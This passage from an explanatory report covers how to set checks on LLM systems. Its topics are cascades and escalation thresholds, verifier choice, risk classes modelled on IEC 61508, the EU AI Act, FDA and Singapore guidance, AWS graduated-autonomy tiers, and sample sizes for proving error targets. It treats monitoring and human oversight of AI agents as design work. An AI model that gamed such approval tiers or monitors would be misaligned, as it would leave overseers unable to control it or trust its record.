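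Cascades can also save too little to justify the risk. Zellinger and Thomson found that using a large model for every question was often better than a cascade once an error cost as little as $0.10. This depended on how well the first model's uncertainty predicted its errors. With Llama 3.1 405B as the first model, the cascade was better until an error cost $10,000, even though Llama did comparatively poorly on its own.

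In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) report better results with newer models. They had the decision model Jev judge which of two responses was better and passed its uncertain cases to GPT-6. With a threshold fixed in advance, the cascade escalated 31% of 1,610 pairs and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the fee. In a live test on two new kinds of work, Jev alone trailed GPT-6 by 14 points. The cascade escalated 74% of those pairs, matched GPT-6's accuracy and saved about a quarter of the fee.

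GPT-6 cost about 1.2 cents per judgment, so a 59% saving is roughly 0.7 cents. If a badly chosen threshold made the cascade two points less accurate, the extra errors would outweigh this saving once each error cost more than about 35 cents. Li and colleagues estimate that picking the threshold that looked best on roughly 100 labelled cases carried about a 45% chance of losing more than two points. Choosing the threshold by a cautious lower estimate of accuracy cut that chance to about 5%.

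In *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) tested a cascade whose last step is a person. A small Llama model answers first, and a larger one estimates the chance that the answer is right, which costs less than writing its own answer. If the estimate is low, the larger model answers the question, and if the estimate itself is too uncertain, the case goes to a person. The system then uses the person's answers to adjust its thresholds.

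On easy school science questions, the best way of scoring answers added more than twice as much accuracy per unit of cost as using the larger model for every question. On harder science questions the advantage was 38%, and on two sets of medical questions there was no clear gain. When the small model scored its own answers, there was no clear gain on any of the four sets.

The small model can also send a case straight to a person. In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025) found that this cut costs by 13.0% and errors by 5.0% on average across six tests, while the share of cases the models declined to answer rose by 4.1%. This works because small and large models tend to fail on the same questions, so the small model's uncertainty partly predicts the large one's. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a model hands over to a stronger one partway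 through an answer. This avoids finishing bad attempts, but the gain depends on how well calibrated the model's running estimate of success is.

### Confident errors and changing cases

Escalating only low-confidence verdicts misses errors made with high confidence. Li and colleagues measured how often Jev's confidence was lower on a randomly chosen wrong verdict than on a randomly chosen right one. The rate was 84% when the two responses being compared had similar styles, but 76% when the worse response was more elaborately written. On free prose with no reference answer, every LLM judge they tested had accuracy close to chance but was still confident.

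Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, also varied the difficulty of the cases by alternating blocks of easy and hard questions. They set a target of accepting at most 20% of wrong answers. They compared their own method, which learns which of two small models to call, with the algorithm from *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, run separately with each model as the weak check.

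| Questions | Wrong answers accepted, 1.5-billion-parameter verifier | Wrong answers accepted, 3-billion-parameter verifier | Wrong answers accepted, learned choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 76.6% | 58.5% | 16.5% |
| Logic puzzles | 55.6% | 83.6% | 18.4% |
| Trivia | 40.3% | 32.5% | 19.9% |
| Algebra | 48.1% | 25.6% | 13.8% |

With a single verifier, the algorithm missed the target every time. This doesn't contradict its guarantee, which allows a wide margin on tests this small (at most 600 questions, with five answers each). On the mathematics questions, the verifiers gave wrong answers an average score of about 0.83, so a high score was very weak evidence that an answer was correct.

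The new method gives each verifier a weight and picks one at random in proportion to the weights. After each answer, it lowers the weights according to this loss:

λ·(s − g)² + (1 − λ)·(verifier's cost)

The score s is compared with g, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ sets how much accuracy matters relative to cost. A score of 0.9 on a wrong answer gives a large penalty, 0.9² = 0.81 before weighting. Because g is known only when the method calls the strong check, those cases get extra weight, as in the earlier algorithm. On mathematics, the method used the cheaper verifier 55% of the time for easy questions and 19% for hard ones. It solved 73.3% of the problems, compared with 69.8% for the better single verifier, and its checks cost about 10% less.

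Learning which verifier to call may not explain the whole improvement. The new method also combined each verifier's score with the agreement among the five answers, and Hajihashemi and Shen didn't test the two changes separately. An operator with only one verifier might get much of the benefit by combining that verifier's score with the agreement among answers.

A change in the mix of cases can also make a fixed threshold unsafe, even if no individual score changes. Suppose that, among refunds scoring above 95%, 1% of those for clothes and 15% of those for electronics are wrong. If electronics make up 5% of these refunds, the overall error rate is 1.7%. If the shop starts selling more electronics and their share rises to 40%, the error rate rises to 6.6%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best rule when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes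 a separate threshold for each class of case. The shop could set a higher threshold for electronics or send all electronics refunds to a reviewer.

It would have to audit refunds the system had accepted to discover the problem. Auditing 5% of them at $3 each costs 15 cents per accepted refund. With 1,000 accepted refunds a day, a week of thorough audits would find about 23 errors instead of the usual six. Recording the product type would show where the errors came from.

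## Setting the level of checking by the risk of the task

Escalation needs a trustworthy score for each case. In the customer-service example, the business can't show that any score is accurate enough for the $20,000 transfers, so a person reviews every one. Large transfers then form a risk class, a kind of task whose minimum level of checking is set before any case arrives.

### Integrity levels in safety engineering

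Engineers have graded safety equipment this way for decades. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. For equipment that rarely has to act, such as a valve that opens when the pressure in a tank gets too high, each level limits how often the equipment may fail when needed.

| Integrity level | Tolerated failures when needed |
|---|---|
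| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The required level depends on how much harm a failure would cause. Suppose the pressure in a tank would become dangerous once every ten years. If an explosion would injure one worker, the engineers might tolerate one every 5,000 years, so the valve may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which is level 2. If an explosion would kill several people, they might tolerate one every 50,000 years, so the limit becomes one failure in 5,000, which is level 3. The standard leaves the choice of tolerable frequency to the people who apply it and their regulators.

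For equipment in constant use, the standard instead limits dangerous failures per hour, and Level 4 allows at most one per 100 million hours. Aviation is stricter, with a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to Rabanser and colleagues.

A check on an LLM system is a little like the valve in that it has to act whenever an output is wrong, and a missed error counts as a failure. The $3 reviewer in the customer-service example misses 20% of errors, so it wouldn't reach even level 1. Two such checks would reach it if their misses were independent, because only 4% of errors would get past both, but not if the misses had a correlation of 0.4, which would raise that share to 10.4%. Issuing refunds doesn't require meeting IEC 61508, but a fairly good reviewer is weak by the standards of safety engineering.

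These failure rates cover only random faults, such as a part wearing out. For design mistakes, including software bugs, IEC 61508 prescribes stricter development methods at higher levels, because a bug causes the same failure whenever the same conditions return. LLMs make some errors only occasionally and others every time, so a low measured error rate is reassuring only for cases like those in the test.

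### How rules and guidance grade AI

The EU's AI Act assigns risk levels to uses of AI, not to models. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels, from banned practices down to uses with minimal or no risk. High-risk uses include sorting job applications, scoring exams and assessing people for loans. A refund assistant probably falls below that level, but an assistant that decided who could get credit would be high-risk.

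Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires this oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and they must stay aware of automation bias.

The article also sets one fixed minimum, for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement if they consider it disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a wrong match could also do great harm.

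Article 14 does not apply yet because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, the rules for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for these systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only postponed the problem.

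The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a scheme for matching tests to risk in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), which covers AI that produces evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. The scheme rates each use by model influence, which is how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how much harm a wrong decision could do. The higher either rating is, the stricter the tests the model should pass and the more the FDA may want to know about it.

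The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In one, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation. Influence and consequence are both high, so the risk is high. In the other, a model checks from pictures whether vials contain the right volume of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is also high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, which makes the model's influence low and the risk medium.

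An independent check can therefore move a model into a lower risk class, even though an error would do just as much harm. This makes sense only if the check catches the kind of error the model makes. Measuring a sample of vials would probably reveal that a whole batch was underfilled, but it would usually miss a single bad vial that the model had also missed.

The FDA's scheme is a draft from January 2025, and it would not be binding even in final form. Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* still lists it as pending. In January 2026 the agency published general principles, *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*.

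Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has a voluntary governance framework that grades individual actions, with organisations deciding when an agent needs a person's approval. It lists four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits set by the user. An operator can tell in advance which actions are irreversible but has to watch the agent at work to notice unusual behaviour, so the framework combines fixed classes with escalation. Similarly, at the "controlled" level of the maturity ladder by McGregor and colleagues, an agent must get the user's explicit consent before any action with irreversible or serious consequences, and the user must be able to interrupt it.

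All these schemes assume that somebody can impose the check. The Australian report *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) instead classifies multi-agent systems by who governs them. One organisation may control every agent, several organisations may share a set of rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. If a customer's AI agent negotiates a refund with a shop's assistant, the shop can check only its own side.

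### Permissions that grow with an agent's record

A class can also change as evidence about an agent accumulates. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes four tiers. Every new agent starts in the first, where it can only read and list information. In the second, it can also make changes, but a person approves the high-risk ones. In the third, it can carry out and modify operations while the system flags anomalies for review. In the fourth, it has full access, and people audit its work only afterwards.

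An agent's tier depends on a score from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions. To enter the third tier, which starts at 71, an agent must score 76 or above throughout that window. If its score later falls below 71, it loses the tier at once. The five-point gap stops an agent near the boundary from moving back and forth between tiers.

Safety makes up only 20% of the score, so an agent with perfect marks for everything else and zero for safety would get 80 and qualify for the third tier. AWS prevents this by setting a separate minimum for safety and immediately demoting any agent that falls below it. Rejections by staff also limit the safety score, which can't exceed 70 if they reject 30% of an agent's proposed actions.

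Fifty actions are very little evidence. Even if all of them are right, we can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 6%. An agent that is wrong 4% of the time, like the customer-service assistant, has a 13% chance of getting through 50 cases without a mistake. A good record on small refunds is also weak evidence about large transfers. AWS sells tools for building this scheme and gives no figures on how often promoted agents go wrong. An operator using the scheme could judge the agent on many more actions and cap the tier for each task, so that the assistant might earn full autonomy for replies but never for transfers.

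### Classes for the customer-service assistant

The business could divide the assistant's three tasks as follows.

| Task | Minimum checks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted reply | Coded policy check and an occasional sample audit | An error costs $2, and the second model pays for itself only above $3.40 |
| Refund | Lookup of the order and current prices, coded limits on single payments and daily totals, the second model, and a person for large or doubtful cases | An error costs $60, which justifies the second model but not a reviewer for every case |
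| Large transfer | Record lookups, coded limits, the second model, two people who check separately, and a one-day hold | An error costs $20,000 and nobody recovers the money |

A reply that promises money belongs in the same risk class as a refund, because the business may have to honour the promise, as Air Canada did. The coded check could look for amounts and for words such as "refund" or "discount" and move replies containing them up a class.

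Having two people review each transfer is easy to justify. In 10,000 transfers, the assistant makes 400 errors and the first reviewer misses 80 of them. At $20,000 each, those 80 errors cost an average of $160 per transfer. A second reviewer, at $3 per transfer, is worth paying for if they catch 2% of the errors the first one missed. The second reviewer should check the order and the bank details without seeing the first reviewer's decision. Neither should know that the second model has passed the transfer, since that could make them careless.

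Unlike the other checks, the one-day hold gives the business a chance to cancel a mistaken transfer that they all missed. If staff notice and cancel half of the mistaken transfers, at $20 of staff time each, the expected cost of an error falls from $20,000 to about $10,000. The hold also makes customers with valid claims wait an extra day, so it would make less sense for a $60 refund.

### Showing that a system meets an error target

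Once a class has a tolerated error rate, the operator needs to know whether the system meets it. Suppose the true error rate is p and the operator checks n cases chosen at random. If the errors are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate of p with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

After n cases without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. If the operator finds one error, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

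| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 470,000 |

The last three rows correspond to the 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy that Rabanser and colleagues want for unattended high-stakes work. They doubt that LLM agents are on course to reach it, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. A straight line through their reliability scores would reach 100% in three years, but it ignores this growing difficulty. They call their findings tentative. They also set a lower standard for tools whose output a person reviews, which is justified only to the extent that the reviewer catches errors.

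The customer-service assistant is right 96% of the time. Its checks would together have to catch 97.5% of its errors to bring wrong transfers below 0.1%, and 99.975% to bring them below 0.001%.

A system needs an error rate well below its target to have a good chance of passing the test. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half of a 0.1% target, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%. An operator who expects a few errors should plan a larger sample from the start rather than start again after every failure, because each new attempt gives the system another chance to pass by luck. A system that is wrong 0.1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing a 3,000-case test, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten.

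The cases also have to resemble the real work. Three thousand refunds for clothes would not show that the assistant can handle electronics, and asking about the same order 3,000 times would show almost nothing. The count has to start again when the model or prompt changes. Auditors can also miss errors, and one who notices only 80% of them would need about 3,750 cases with no errors found to show an error rate below 0.1%.

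High-stakes tasks are often rare, which makes them the hardest to test. A business that makes 50 large transfers a month would need five years to collect 3,000, and it would have changed its model many times by then. It could replay old transfers if its records show what the right outcome was. It could also test the checks directly by planting errors. If the assistant is wrong 4% of the time and its checks catch all 120 planted errors, the checks' combined miss rate is below about 2.5%, so uncaught errors would affect less than about 0.1% of transfers (2.5% of 4%). This test might take only a week, but the estimate holds only if the 4% error rate stays stable and the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

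Testing alone is impractical for the strictest targets. Demonstrating a rate of no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours would take three billion hours without one, so aircraft makers also analyse their designs and install backup systems. A business that can't run enough tests to show that its assistant makes transfers safely enough without human reviewers should keep them, even if it has no evidence that the assistant is unsafe alone.

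### Where classes and averages go wrong

The cost of an error can vary widely within a class, so an average can hide cases that are worth reviewing. The $60 average for refunds could come from a shop where an error costs $20 on 90% of refunds and $420 on the other 10%. The average is below the $95 at which a reviewer pays for itself, but $420 is well above it, and also above the roughly $180 to $240 that applies when the second model has already checked the case. Reviewing only the $420 cases would therefore cost the shop less than reviewing every refund or none.

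Splitting the class by amount solves most of this. Within each class, the operator can still use confidence scores to send doubtful cases to a stronger check, as long as every case still gets at least the minimum check, however high its score. The minimum check will sometimes be wasted on an easy case, but it protects against confident errors, which the scores can't detect.

The cost of an error is often just a guess, but a rough guess is usually enough to choose a class. Reviewing large transfers is worthwhile as long as a mistake costs more than $95, so the $20,000 estimate could be 200 times too high without changing the decision. The $2 estimate for replies is closer to a boundary, since the second model becomes worthwhile when an error costs $3.40. But even if the true figure were $4, leaving replies unchecked would lose the business only about one cent per reply. Some harms, such as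 an unfair rejection for a job, have no obvious price. The EU and the FDA avoid the problem by grading harm in words, which requires people to agree only on which errors are worse.

Average loss is a poor guide when a single error could be ruinous. Suppose a company with $1 million in assets carries out 1,000 operations a year, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a $5 million loss. The average loss is $50 per operation, so a check that prevents all such losses but costs $60 per operation fails the rule for when a check pays. But without the check, the company has a 1% chance of going bankrupt each year. Many owners would pay $10,000 a year more than the average loss to avoid that risk, just as people buy insurance that costs more than its average payout.

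The same company also has a reason to check too little. It can't lose more than the $1 million it has, so its own average loss is only $10 per operation, and other people bear the remaining $40. A purely selfish owner would refuse a $20 check that is clearly worth its price to everyone combined. In the Los Angeles debt cases, too, a mistaken judgment harms the defendant, not the debt collector who asked for it or the court that saved time on the review. Calculating more carefully won't help if the operator leaves out other people's losses, which is the best argument for setting minimum checks by law or making operators pay for the harm they cause.

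Hard limits protect against ruinous losses without anyone having to estimate their probability. If code limits the assistant's transfers to $100,000 a day and somebody reviews the total each evening, the assistant can't lose more than $100,000 before a person looks, even if every transfer is wrong. The limit also caps the loss from one misunderstanding that affects hundreds of cases. It will sometimes block a valid transfer, so staff need a way to raise it that doesn't go through the assistant.

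Making actions reversible helps in a similar way. AWS's scheme records the state of the data before each action so that operators can restore it. Similarly, a hold on a payment lets operators cancel it before it goes through. Neither measure can undo a disclosure of private data, so that kind of action needs a strong check beforehand.

A fixed minimum can become a formality. A reviewer who clicks "approve" 200 times a day without checking still satisfies a rule that a person must approve every transfer, and approval fatigue makes this quite likely. Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do but sets no catch rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how authorities might test compliance, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether the oversight works. Only an experiment can show whether anyone presses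 a stop button in time, since a checklist just confirms that the button exists. A business could copy IEC 61508 and write the minimum for its own transfers as a performance target, such as missing no more than one planted error in ten.
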